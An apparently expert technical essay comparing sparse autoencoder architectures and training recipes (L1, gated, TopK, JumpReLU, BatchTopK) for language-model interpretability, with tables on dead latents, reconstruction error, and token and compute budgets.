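At layer 6 the L1 SAE needed almost six times as many active latents as the gated SAE, but only 39% of its dictionary was alive. It had about 40% fewer live latents than the gated SAE despite the same training compute, so the matching failed and the ratio of six probably overstates the benefit of the gate. The problem is worse in the residual stream at layer 27, where no L1 SAE kept more than about 3% of its latents alive or recovered more than 62% of the loss. The gated SAEs there kept about 30% alive and recovered between 82% and 90%, but that difference mostly reflects failed training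 runs.

The extra width probably helped the L1 SAEs only slightly. On the Pythia curve for TopK, 50% more latents would lower the error by about 5%. The scaling formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK SAEs on GPT-4 gives about 3%, for 131,072 latents and a $k$ of 32. Halving L0 has a much larger effect, raising the error by about 24% on the Pythia curve. Matching width instead of compute would thus have made the gated advantage slightly larger without changing the conclusion. The choice matters more when comparing TopK with JumpReLU, because their errors in the Pythia table differ by only 3% to 11%.

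### Why a wider SAE has an easier task

Gao and colleagues argue that comparing errors across widths is unfair even when compute is equal. People train SAEs to get the latents, and a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck, so it reaches a low error more easily whether or not its latents are any better. The best loss for a given amount of compute is a sensible target for language models because people who train them usually care only about the predictions.

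Counting bits shows how much looser. The number of ways to choose $k$ active latents out of $M$ is $\binom{M}{k}$, so specifying the choice takes

$$\log_2 \binom{M}{k} \approx k\log_2 M - \log_2 k!$$

bits. For 32 active latents out of 131,072, that is about 426 bits. Each doubling of the width adds one bit per active latent, or 32 bits here, without changing L0. Two SAEs with the same L0 and different widths are therefore not equally constrained.

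Gao's team uses an extreme case to show that a better sparsity-reconstruction frontier does not always mean a better SAE. An infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct all of them perfectly, but its dictionary would be a lookup table with no structure to interpret.

Despite this objection, an equal-compute test is convincing when the narrower SAE wins. In the gated comparison, the gated SAE was narrower because it uses more compute per latent, and it had the lower error even though its bottleneck was tighter. If the wider L1 SAE had won, a reader couldn't have told whether it had learned a better dictionary or had only used its extra bits.

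OpenAI's team distinguishes two ways of choosing how long to train. One finds the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute, whether or not the SAE has converged. The other trains each width until the error stops improving, however much compute that takes. The best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget, and the largest rate that still converged fell with width in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. A researcher who widens a baseline to match compute therefore has to retune its learning rate, or the wider SAE may look worse than it is.

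The result of a comparison at equal width still depends on which width is chosen. At an L0 of 128, error fell faster with width for TopK SAEs than for L1 SAEs, so the gap between them grew. The gap between TopK and JumpReLU in the Pythia table also grows with width when I compare them at the same L0, from about 5% at 4,096 latents to 9% at 16,384 and 11% at 65,536.

### Counting only the latents that fire

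Dead latents may explain why the TopK and JumpReLU errors diverge. Yin and colleagues count a latent as alive if it fires at least once in about 4.1 million evaluation tokens. By that count, most JumpReLU latents in the wider Pythia SAEs are dead, while most TopK latents are alive. The table shows SAEs with an L0 of about 20. The JumpReLU errors are interpolated from an L0 of 19 to exactly 20.

| Width | TopK: live latents | TopK: error | JumpReLU: live latents | JumpReLU: error |
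|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,100 (99.8%) | 3.11 | 2,500 (62.2%) | 3.28 |
| 16,384 | 16,200 (98.6%) | 2.63 | 6,700 (40.9%) | 2.90 |
| 65,536 | 59,200 (90.3%) | 2.35 | 14,400 (22.0%) | 2.64 |

The widest JumpReLU SAE has about as many live latents as the middle TopK SAE, and almost the same error. The middle JumpReLU SAE has 6,700 live latents and an error of 2.90, and interpolating the TopK errors to the same number of live latents gives 2.93. At an L0 of 40, the two types again differ by less than 1% when they have equal numbers of live latents. On this model, TopK's lead at equal width seems to come from having more live latents after training.

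Comparing the same SAEs at equal compute leads to a different conclusion. A training step for the 65,536-latent JumpReLU SAE takes roughly four times as much arithmetic as one for the 16,384-latent TopK SAE, but its error is no lower. TopK is therefore the better choice here for a fixed compute budget, whatever caused the dead latents.

The pattern does not hold on Gemma 2 2B. At a width of 65,536 and the lowest sparsity level, 50.8% of JumpReLU latents were alive, against 87.3% for TopK. The JumpReLU SAE still had the lower error, 2.097 against 2.123 (in different units from the Pythia figures), but its L0 was about 22 and TopK's was 20. Correcting for that difference puts TopK ahead by a little over 1%. Judging by how TopK's error changes between widths, having 70% more live latents should have given it a lead of about 4%. Each live JumpReLU latent therefore seems to contribute slightly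 more to reconstruction on this model.

SAEs whose share of live latents changed during fine-tuning give a stronger reason for caution. Yin's team fine-tuned the 4,096-latent JumpReLU SAE on Pythia with an L0 of 38, using their own activation function. The live share rose from 75.9% to 96.9%, but the error stayed at 2.62, above the value of about 2.54 expected from the TopK curve. In a control with the activation function frozen, another JumpReLU SAE went from 81.0% to 99.9% alive, and its error fell only from 1.34 to 1.33. Conversely, fine-tuning the widest TopK SAE at an L0 of 20 silenced about 13,000 latents and raised the error by only 0.01.

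Many latents that count as alive therefore contribute almost nothing. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 20, the average latent fires about 1,250 times in 4.1 million tokens, but a single firing is enough to count as alive. Fine-tuning lasted only about 20 million tokens, and revived latents might have become useful with more training. Even so, these results make it hard to claim that reviving the dead JumpReLU latents would close the gap. A third factor, such as how evenly training spreads activity over the dictionary, could cause both the low share of live latents and the higher error.

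The number of latents counted as live also depends on the test for dead ones. A latent that fires once in 8 million tokens would usually be alive under Gao and colleagues' 10-million-token rule and dead under Yin's. Balagansky and colleagues' cut-off, one activation in 100,000 tokens, is much stricter than either. Working widths are comparable only when they are measured with the same definition and evaluation set, and a histogram of how often latents fire is more informative than a single percentage. Explaining why one study's JumpReLU SAEs keep nearly all their latents while another's lose most of them requires comparing the training recipes.

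### Matching the number of tokens

SAEBench trains every SAE type and width on the same number of tokens, about 500 million, and does not adjust for how much compute each step takes. The JumpReLU paper used 8 billion tokens, about sixteen times as many.

A fixed token budget favours narrow SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $M^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, so an SAE with 65,536 latents would need about five times as many tokens as one with 4,096. Each token also takes more compute in a wider SAE, so the compute needed for convergence grows roughly as $M^{1.6}$. We can use the gated runs to roughly check SAEBench's budget. If SAEs with 131,072 to 196,608 latents level off after about a billion tokens, the same exponent implies that an SAE with 65,536 latents needs 500 to 700 million. SAEBench's budget would then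 be slightly too small for its widest SAEs and ample for the others, though this estimate applies an exponent measured on one model to another.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the token budget in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs (the last must also reconstruct the input from nested subsets of its dictionary) on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160m and Qwen3-8B. Using SAEBench's settings, they compared budgets of 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a budget of 500 million. The table gives the loss recovered on Gemma 2 2B for SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80 to 85.

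| Type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| JumpReLU | 97.7% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 97.9% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| L1 | 95.6% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

L1 comes last at every budget across a hundredfold range of data, a little over two percentage points behind BatchTopK. The other three types are too close to rank. Yin and colleagues note that SAEBench computes Gemma's losses in a low-precision number format, which rounds them to steps of 1/64. One step is about 0.16 percentage points of loss recovered on this model, and the largest gap between BatchTopK and JumpReLU is about two steps.

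Wider dictionaries gained more from additional data, as the convergence estimate predicts. At 5 million tokens, JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents both recovered 97.7% of the loss. At 500 million, the wider one recovered 99.0% and the narrower one 98.7%. Comparing SAEs trained on too few tokens can therefore hide the benefit of width, although this difference is also only about two rounding steps.

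The training budget can also shift L0. With 65,536 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.03, the L1 SAE's L0 rose from 304 after 5 million tokens to 378 after 500 million. At the smaller width and a coefficient of 0.012, it fell from 1,400 to 1,290. L0 barely changed for BatchTopK SAEs and for JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0. Anyone comparing L1 SAEs across budgets has to match L0 again at each budget.

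The design of Ghosh and colleagues' study limits what its result implies about compute. They kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations in each buffer, so the language model still processed the full stream of text, and the small samples were more varied than a short run over less text would provide. They report that the number of optimisation steps was fixed and that each selected activation was used once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 steps, against 244,000 for the full budget. It is unclear how much of the small-budget SAEs' disadvantage came from less data and how much from fewer updates. The study also included neither plain TopK nor gated SAEs.

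A training budget large enough to rank SAE types by error may be too small for claims about individual latents. Ghosh's team matched the latents of each reduced-data SAE one to one with those of the 500-million-token SAE of the same type. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with cosine similarities above 0.7. On Gemma 2 2B, 2.2% of BatchTopK latents were shared at 5 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million, compared with 28.4% and 47.3% for L1. At 50 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE in the table was within 0.2 points of its final loss recovered, but most of its latents still had no match in the 500-million-token SAE. Some of that mismatch might remain at any budget, and only a second 500-million-token run with a different seed would show how much.

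## Is the comparison between architectures or between training recipes?

Most published rankings compare whole training procedures, and the labels "L1", "gated" and "JumpReLU" each cover at least two. Changing the training procedure while keeping the activation function can shift an SAE's frontier by about as much as the gaps papers report between SAE types.

### Three ways to train an L1 SAE

The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced the norm-weighted L1 penalty, in place of the 2023 rule that every decoder column has length one. Anthropic considers this the most important of several changes, yet it does not alter what an L1 SAE can achieve. Write $g_i = f_i\,\|d_i\|$ and $u_i = d_i/\|d_i\|$, and the newer loss becomes

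$$\Big\|x - b_{dec} - \sum_i g_i\,u_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i g_i$$

This is the older loss for an SAE whose decoder columns $u_i$ have length one. Every SAE under the newer loss therefore has an equivalent under the older one with the same reconstruction, L0 and penalty. The two losses have the same best SAE, so choosing between them changes only the path gradient descent takes towards it.

How an SAE is trained matters a great deal in practice. With the 2023 setup, Anthropic's wide SAEs often had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. With the 2024 setup, fewer than 1% of latents were dead, without any procedure for reviving them. Anthropic also changed the initial column lengths and the schedules for the penalty and the learning rate, among other things, and did not test every change separately. The gated paper's L1 baselines used the older kind of recipe, and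 at some sites almost all of the baselines' latents died. A newer L1 recipe might have produced stronger baselines.

Anthropic generally adopted a change to its training recipe if it consistently lowered the training loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified the setup at roughly equal loss. But that loss is the sum of the error and the L1 penalty, so it doesn't measure L0 directly. In one case, halving the number of latents and doubling the training time changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. On a curve with a slope of −0.315, like the Pythia one, that corresponds to about 11% less error at equal L0, as much as the largest gap between TopK and JumpReLU in the Pythia table. An L1 baseline tuned on its own loss may therefore have much more error at a given L0 than it would with a better recipe.

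The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a third version, which keeps the ReLU but replaces the L1 penalty on each activation with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(B f_i)$$

The slope of this penalty is $A/\cosh^2(Bf_i)$. Near $f_i = 0$ it is about $A$, the same as for an L1 penalty with coefficient $A$. It drops to 42% of $A$ at $f_i = 1/B$ and to 1% at $f_i = 3/B$, so the penalty barely shrinks strong activations.

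SAEs trained this way recovered more of the language model's loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin. The activation function was still a ReLU, so this gain came from the penalty. But the latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. They could not fix the problem and put the method aside.

### Two losses for the same gated encoder

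In the JumpReLU paper, gated SAEs had similar curves whether they were trained with the original loss or with the norm-weighted penalty and an unfrozen decoder, so the choice of loss probably has little effect on how they rank there.

The dictionaries were less alike. With the original loss, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to use resampling, which periodically re-initialises dead latents, and about 40% of the latents at layer 20 were still dead. The norm-weighted version needed no resampling.

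Any gap between tied gated and JumpReLU SAEs comes from training, since their encoders are equivalent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example unrelated to reconstruction. It counts latents whose decoder direction points towards the embedding of a single token. Among SAEBench's SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the JumpReLU SAE had 157 such latents and the gated SAE had 63. The L1, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had between 150 and 162, although their activation functions differ. This is only suggestive, because there was one SAE per type and their L0 values may have differed, but it is what one would expect if training procedure mattered more than the form of the activation.

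### DeepMind's JumpReLU and Anthropic's

The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) sets out a JumpReLU recipe that shares its activation function with DeepMind's and little else.

| | DeepMind, July 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | number of active latents | sum of $\tanh(4 f_i \lVert d_i \rVert)$ |
| Parameters that the penalty trains | thresholds | thresholds, encoder and decoder |
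| Loss term for inactive latents | none | pre-activation loss |
| Decoder columns | length one | any length |
| Penalty reaches full strength | after 40 million tokens | at the end of training |
| Learning rate | 0.00007 | 0.0002, falling to zero over the last 20% |
| Momentum (Adam's $\beta_1$) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |

The sparsity penalty combines a threshold with the tanh penalty that Anthropic had put aside a year earlier. For strong activations, it nearly counts the active latents. A latent contributes 0.999 to the sum when $f_i\,\|d_i\|$ is 1 and 0.76 when it is 0.25.

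Unlike DeepMind's penalty, Anthropic's also trains the encoder and decoder. Its gradient with respect to an activation is proportional to $1/\cosh^2(4f_i\|d_i\|)$, so it pushes weak activations down, as an L1 penalty does, and barely affects strong ones. DeepMind had also tried training the other parameters through its L0 penalty, using extra substitute derivatives, and found that this worked less well than training only the thresholds through it. Because the penalties differ, the two teams' choices don't contradict each other, but neither choice can be assumed to work with the other penalty.

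The pre-activation loss keeps latents from dying. As *Sparse but Wrong* writes it, it is

$$\lambda_P\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i(x))\,\|d_i\|$$

When a latent's pre-activation is below its threshold, this term raises the pre-activation and lowers the threshold until they meet. Its coefficient is only 0.000003 because it acts on nearly every latent for every token. Anthropic's formula uses the activation $f_i$ instead of the pre-activation $\pi_i$ used here. An inactive latent has an activation of zero and passes no gradient to its encoder weights, so the formula as printed would lower thresholds without training the encoder. The term's name suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation, but someone working from the text could implement either version.

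DeepMind trained its SAEs without such a term, and they still had few dead latents after 8 billion tokens. The JumpReLU SAEs in SAEBench had mostly dead latents at large widths, but they trained on a sixteenth as many tokens. Training length could therefore explain the difference, as could the learning rate or the definition of "dead".

DeepMind uses a bandwidth of 0.001 and Anthropic uses 2, but the teams also scale activations differently. DeepMind scales them to a mean squared length of one, and Anthropic to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 60 for Gemma 2 9B. On Anthropic's scale, DeepMind's bandwidth would be about 0.06, so Anthropic's is still more than thirty times as large. The larger bandwidth lets many more tokens influence each threshold, but it makes the estimate of the slope more biased.

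Anthropic also starts training with very dense SAEs, in which about 10,000 latents fire on each token, and strengthens the penalty throughout the run. An experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* suggests why going from dense to sparse is safer. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average. All the SAEs finished training at an L0 of 11. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones at the end. Both had the same activation function and final L0, so the schedule caused the difference.

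### Testing Anthropic's recipe

Anthropic asked readers to treat the January update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, said it had not extensively ablated its choices, and published no benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran some of the missing tests. On the same artificial data, a wide range of penalty coefficients gave an L0 close to the true value of 11.

By contrast, Chanin never got DeepMind's version to work on toy data. On language models it needed about 2 billion tokens, and for roughly the first billion, L0 hardly responded to the coefficient. That is one practitioner's experience, but SAEBench's JumpReLU SAEs for Pythia came close to most of their L0 targets after about 500 million tokens.

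Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs, using Anthropic's recipe, and BatchTopK SAEs on a billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared the two by sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents (here 16) can classify labelled text. The two performed similarly at low L0, but the JumpReLU SAEs did much better at high L0.

*Sparse but Wrong* suggests that JumpReLU's separate thresholds are part of the reason, and that a threshold with its own gradient can adjust together with the other weights, which BatchTopK's cannot. The first explanation is about the activation function and the second is about training. The experiment can't separate them because the BatchTopK SAEs also had a higher learning rate (0.0003 against 0.0002), decoder columns of length one, and a different loss for dead latents. The Gemma comparison didn't include SAEs trained with DeepMind's loss, so it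 shows that Anthropic's recipe works well but not that it beats DeepMind's older one.

### How a baseline ends up weaker

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most runs on it. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in a preliminary study that low momentum gave JumpReLU SAEs slightly better curves, and they then trained every SAE type with zero momentum. They also swept the JumpReLU bandwidth, but they describe no comparable search for TopK or gated SAEs, which they trained with JumpReLU's learning rate. They did take some care over the baselines. They trained the second version of the gated SAE, confirmed that their fast approximation of TopK matched the exact operation, and gave TopK the auxiliary loss for dead latents, which slightly improved its curve.

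Searching more settings also produces better results by luck. Suppose, for example, that the random seed alone changes an SAE's error with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9% better than a typical run, on average. A team that tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline would then report a lead of nearly 2%, on average, even if the methods were equally good and none of the settings mattered. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the luck, but the new method keeps any real benefit from its longer search.

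Tuning can change whether a whole approach seems to work. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* tested whether SAEs could steer a language model on the task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The original tests used SAEs that had not been optimised much. A more exhaustive search later found SAEs that came close to features computed with knowledge of how the model solves the task.

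Settings that work on one model may also do little on another. Anthropic found that "ghost grads", a method of passing gradients to dead latents, greatly improved one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. A bug had applied the method to every latent at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Copying a baseline from a small-model paper can also copy accidental effects like this one.

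### Changing one thing at a time

To isolate the effect of an activation function, a researcher would train two SAEs with the same loss, the same initial weights and the same tokens in the same order, and change only that function. Both need the same number of tuning runs, but their final settings can differ, since the best learning rate for one may be poor for the other. Repeating the whole procedure with several seeds shows whether the difference between the two SAEs is larger than the variation between seeds.

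Architecture and training recipe are hard to separate because some combinations of activation function and loss don't train. A commenter asked the DeepMind team whether JumpReLU's gains came from the activation function or from the L0 penalty. The team replied that it could not swap in a ReLU, because a ReLU has no threshold for the L0 penalty to train, so the SAE would in effect have no sparsity penalty. Keeping the JumpReLU and replacing the L0 penalty with L1 gave worse curves. The team did not recall whether these were better or worse than the curves for gated SAEs, only that they were not significantly better.

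| | L1 penalty | tanh penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | standard L1 SAE | better curve than L1, with many very frequent latents | does not train with DeepMind's method |
| JumpReLU | worse curve than with the L0 penalty | Anthropic's 2025 recipe | DeepMind's 2024 recipe |

The results in the table come from different models and codebases, but they suggest that the loss matters, since changing the penalty moved the curve in both rows. The best evidence that the activation function matters comes from Yin and colleagues, who fine-tuned an L1 SAE and gained far more when its activation function could change than when it stayed a ReLU.

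Other studies control part of the recipe. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs, covering five types at six sparsity targets on three language models, all with the same width and training corpus and with normalised decoder columns. If the columns had length one throughout training, the L1 SAEs were trained with the older version of their recipe, so a shared setting can still favour some types over others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained five types at seven matched L0 values on artificial data, with 4,096 latents and 200 million samples each. It used the hyperparameters that SynthSAEBench recommends, so its runs are easy to reproduce, but it didn't tune them separately for each type.

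*C²R* (2026) runs the opposite ablation. It keeps BatchTopK, adds a loss term intended to improve the latents, and compares this with plain BatchTopK at four values of $k$ in one public codebase. The activation function therefore can't explain any difference between the two. However, a new loss term normally has a coefficient to tune, which gives the new method more tuning attempts than the baseline.

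Cho and colleagues come closest to claiming that the recipe is responsible. They deleted single-token latents and measured how far the matching token fell in the model's ranking of likely next tokens. Deleting BatchTopK latents had a larger effect than deleting latents from DeepMind's released JumpReLU SAEs (p = 0.004). But when they compared a TopK and a JumpReLU SAE of equal width from another source, at one layer, the JumpReLU latents had the larger effect (p = 0.036). They conclude that the activation function alone does not explain the differences, and that the recipe, the training corpus and the width remain possible explanations. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is limited. The second comparison used TopK instead of BatchTopK and had only 142 matched cases, and TopK and JumpReLU SAEs need different losses anyway.

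### Who gets the credit

One view is that the recipe is part of the method. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives this view a mathematical basis by showing that the common activation functions are each the solution to a small optimisation problem. Given a pre-activation $z$, choose the activation $f \ge 0$ that minimises

$$(f - z)^2 + R(f)$$

where $R$ is a sparsity penalty. If $R(f) = \lambda f$, the best choice is $z - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative, which is a shifted ReLU. If $R$ charges $\lambda$ for any non-zero $f$, keeping $z$ costs $\lambda$ and dropping it costs $z^2$, so the best choice is to keep $z$ unchanged whenever it exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. That is a JumpReLU. (DeepMind's training condition gives the same threshold for a latent that doesn't overlap with any other.) A limit of $k$ non-zero values gives TopK. On this account, an L0 penalty and a JumpReLU belong together, and an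 ablation that separates them tests a combination nobody would choose.

The argument covers only the activation function and the penalty. Initial column lengths, learning-rate schedules and methods of reviving dead latents do not follow from any choice of $R$, and many of them work with several types of SAE. For example, the norm-weighted penalty began in an L1 recipe and then removed the need for resampling in gated SAEs. The opposing view is that a gain from such a part should not count in favour of the activation function it was introduced with. If the baseline could use the part too, it should have it.

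Comparing complete recipes, each tuned as well as possible, is reasonable for deciding which SAE to train, but a claim that thresholds beat ReLUs needs an ablation that isolates the activation function. When a paper compares recipes but words its conclusion as a claim about architectures, later papers rely on a ranking of architectures that was only tested with particular recipes. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) chose JumpReLU for its SAEs on Qwen3 models because earlier work had found it slightly better than gated and TopK SAEs. It also copied DeepMind's L0 penalty, so the earlier result at least applies to the same loss. *Sparse but Wrong* likewise treats JumpReLU as state of the art, but trains it with Anthropic's recipe, which the DeepMind comparison never tested.

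## Which reported gains hold up when the frontiers are matched?

L1 SAEs reconstruct worse than the newer types in every large comparison that includes them, even at matched L0. The differences among gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs are much smaller. TopK beats JumpReLU in some studies and not in others, depending on the model, the width and the measure of quality.

Most of the evidence comes from three comparisons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK, L1, gated and ProLU SAEs (ProLU is another activation function with a learned threshold) with 32,768 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. At a given L0, TopK had a lower normalised error than L1 and ProLU and was about level with gated. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs with 131,000 latents on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B.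 Measured by delta loss, JumpReLU beat gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. The team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement", partly because it trains without an auxiliary loss or a sorting step.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of sparse autoencoder on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. They ranked the widest Gemma SAEs by loss recovered. Below an L0 of 100, the order from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and L1. P-anneal is an L1 variant whose penalty moves gradually towards a count of active latents. Between 100 and 500, most types converged, but p-anneal and L1 stayed behind.

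OpenAI's and DeepMind's new methods came first or joint first in the companies' own studies. The SAEBench team had less to gain from its ranking, because p-anneal, a method from earlier work led by team member Karvonen, came sixth of seven.

| Claim | Gao and colleagues | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK beats L1 | yes, by more at larger widths | no L1 SAEs | yes | consistent |
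| Gated beats L1 | yes | yes, at equal compute, in the earlier gated paper | yes | consistent |
| TopK beats gated | about level | no ranking of the two | yes below an L0 of 100, then similar | depends on L0 |
| JumpReLU beats gated | no JumpReLU SAEs | yes | yes below 100, then similar | consistent at low L0 |
| JumpReLU beats TopK | no JumpReLU SAEs | level or slightly ahead | no below 100, then similar | reversed between studies |
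| BatchTopK beats TopK | no BatchTopK SAEs | no BatchTopK SAEs | yes below 100, then similar | consistent, but with few tests |

### L1 stays behind

L1 SAEs came last even with an updated training recipe. Gao and colleagues used the 2023 recipe for their L1 SAEs, and the first release of SAEBench used it too. For the second release, Karvonen and colleagues switched to Anthropic's norm-weighted recipe from April 2024 and standardised the training hyperparameters across SAE types, but L1 still had the worst loss recovered.

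Yin and colleagues remeasured SAEBench's L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs under a single protocol, so we can estimate the gap from their tables. The comparison below estimates TopK's error at the L0 of each L1 SAE by interpolating on log axes. The Pythia errors are multiplied by 100 and the Gemma errors are in raw units.

| Model | Width | L0 | L1 error | TopK error at that L0 | L1's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
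| Pythia-160m | 4,096 | 44 | 3.68 | 2.41 | 53% |
| | 16,384 | 55 | 3.07 | 1.84 | 67% |
| | 65,536 | 59 | 2.68 | 1.58 | 70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 85 | 2.55 | 2.03 | 25% |
| | 16,384 | 111 | 2.01 | 1.51 | 33% |
| | 65,536 | 127 | 1.66 | 1.23 | 36% |

The gap grows with width on both models, as Gao and colleagues found on GPT-2. Part of that growth occurs because the L1 SAEs' L0 also rises with width, and the gap widens with L0. This effect is small on Pythia, where L1's extra error at a width of 4,096 grows only from 53% to 58% as L0 rises from 44 to 79. On Gemma, L1's extra error reaches about 60% at the two larger widths once L0 passes 400.

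Gao and colleagues also found that TopK's advantage was larger on the language model's loss than on squared error. The Pythia figures show the same pattern. At an L0 of 44, the narrowest L1 SAE has 1.5 times the squared error of TopK but 2.3 times the delta loss.

The errors in the table are for SAEs as trained. Pruning weak activations at test time or refining the active values could narrow the gap, but part of it remained when Gao and colleagues refined the active values in both L1 and TopK SAEs.

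### Gated SAEs and very frequent latents

JumpReLU SAEs beat gated SAEs in both studies that compared them, but JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also contain more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared TopK and gated SAEs with L1 SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024*, which Anthropic asks readers to treat as preliminary. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, Cunningham and Conerly found more of these very frequent latents in TopK SAEs than in gated ones, and found the latents harder to interpret when L0 was high. Rajamanoharan's team then found the same excess in its own TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

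Latents that fire on at least 10% of tokens make up at most 0.06% of the dictionary in the DeepMind SAEs, but they can still account for a noticeable part of L0. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 0.06% is about 79 latents, which together would add at least about 8 to L0. All the SAEs in that test had an L0 below 100.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated SAEs may already be close to the best frontier available without very frequent latents. If so, a JumpReLU loss that discouraged those latents would push JumpReLU's curve back towards the gated one. Anthropic's SAEs trained with a tanh penalty fit this idea, since they also had a better curve and many very frequent latents. Nobody has tested it directly by comparing the SAE types at equal L0 with the same limit on how often a latent may fire.

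The Othello study, *From States to Dynamics*, placed gated first among eight families at a roughly matched L0, but it tested how well they detected illegal moves, which is weak evidence about reconstruction. It also compared five earlier releases trained on raw activations with three SAEs trained for the study on standardised activations.

### TopK against JumpReLU

The ranking of TopK and JumpReLU differs between studies. The remeasured SAEBench SAEs partly explain why, because the same two recipes rank differently on different models. The next table compares the two types at the L0 of each JumpReLU SAE, again using interpolated TopK errors. Each cell gives the type with the lower error and the size of its lead.

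| Model and L0 | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, near 80 | TopK by 1% | TopK by 8% | TopK by 13% |
| Pythia-160m, near 320 | TopK by 7% | TopK by 12% | TopK by 19% |
| Gemma 2 2B, near 80 | JumpReLU by 2% | level | TopK by 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, near 320 | JumpReLU by 6% | JumpReLU by 4% | JumpReLU by 1% |

On Pythia, TopK also leads at lower L0 values. With 65,536 latents, its error is 2.35 against JumpReLU's 2.69 near an L0 of 20, and 1.82 against 2.15 near 40. The JumpReLU SAEs have slightly fewer active latents in both pairs, but TopK is still 11% to 12% ahead after correcting for this. Its lead near 320 is less certain because the Pythia curve bends sharply there, and at the largest width the lead could be as low as 13%.

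In every row, JumpReLU does worse relative to TopK as width grows. Its share of live latents also falls. Near an L0 of 80 on Gemma, the share drops from 99.6% at the smallest width to 89.5% and then 66.8%, while TopK stays at about 90% or above. DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs were twice as wide as the widest of these, yet had few dead latents after training on 8 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as SAEBench used. JumpReLU may therefore match TopK at large widths only when training keeps its latents alive. That would explain why the two studies differ, although reviving dead JumpReLU latents by fine-tuning barely reduced the error on Pythia.

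The choice of metric is a second possible reason for the disagreement. On Pythia with 4,096 latents, the JumpReLU SAE has a lower delta loss than the TopK SAE (0.116 against 0.125) with slightly fewer active latents (an L0 of 155 against 160), although squared error doesn't show which is better. At an equal L0 of about 80, JumpReLU has about 1% more squared error than TopK but about 4% less delta loss. DeepMind ranked its SAEs mainly by delta loss, which would have favoured JumpReLU slightly if the same pattern holds on Gemma 2 9B. At the largest Pythia width, TopK does better on both measures, so the choice of metric can't explain the whole disagreement.

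The model matters too, but it is hard to say why. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report, without showing the figures, that preliminary experiments on Pythia models gave very similar results to those on Gemma 2 9B. SAEBench's results on Pythia conflict with this. The two teams used different training lengths and may have used different Pythia models, so the conflict more likely comes from training than from Pythia itself.

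### BatchTopK's lead over TopK

Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda first reported the gain from BatchTopK in a forum post, *BatchTopK*. With 12,288 latents, BatchTopK beat TopK at several values of $k$. They attributed this to adaptive sparsity, which means that some tokens can use more latents than others.

Their histogram of active latents per token has a separate peak at very low counts, covering about one token in 128. They suspect that these tokens are the markers that open each sequence, since their sequences were 128 tokens long. A gain that came only from using fewer latents on these markers would be of little interest, and it would also be very small. With a $k$ of 32, using one latent on the marker instead of 32 frees 31 latents, or about 0.24 for each of the other 127 tokens. That is less than 1% of L0, and at a slope of −0.315 it lowers the error by about 0.2%. A noticeable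 gain therefore has to come from differences among ordinary tokens.

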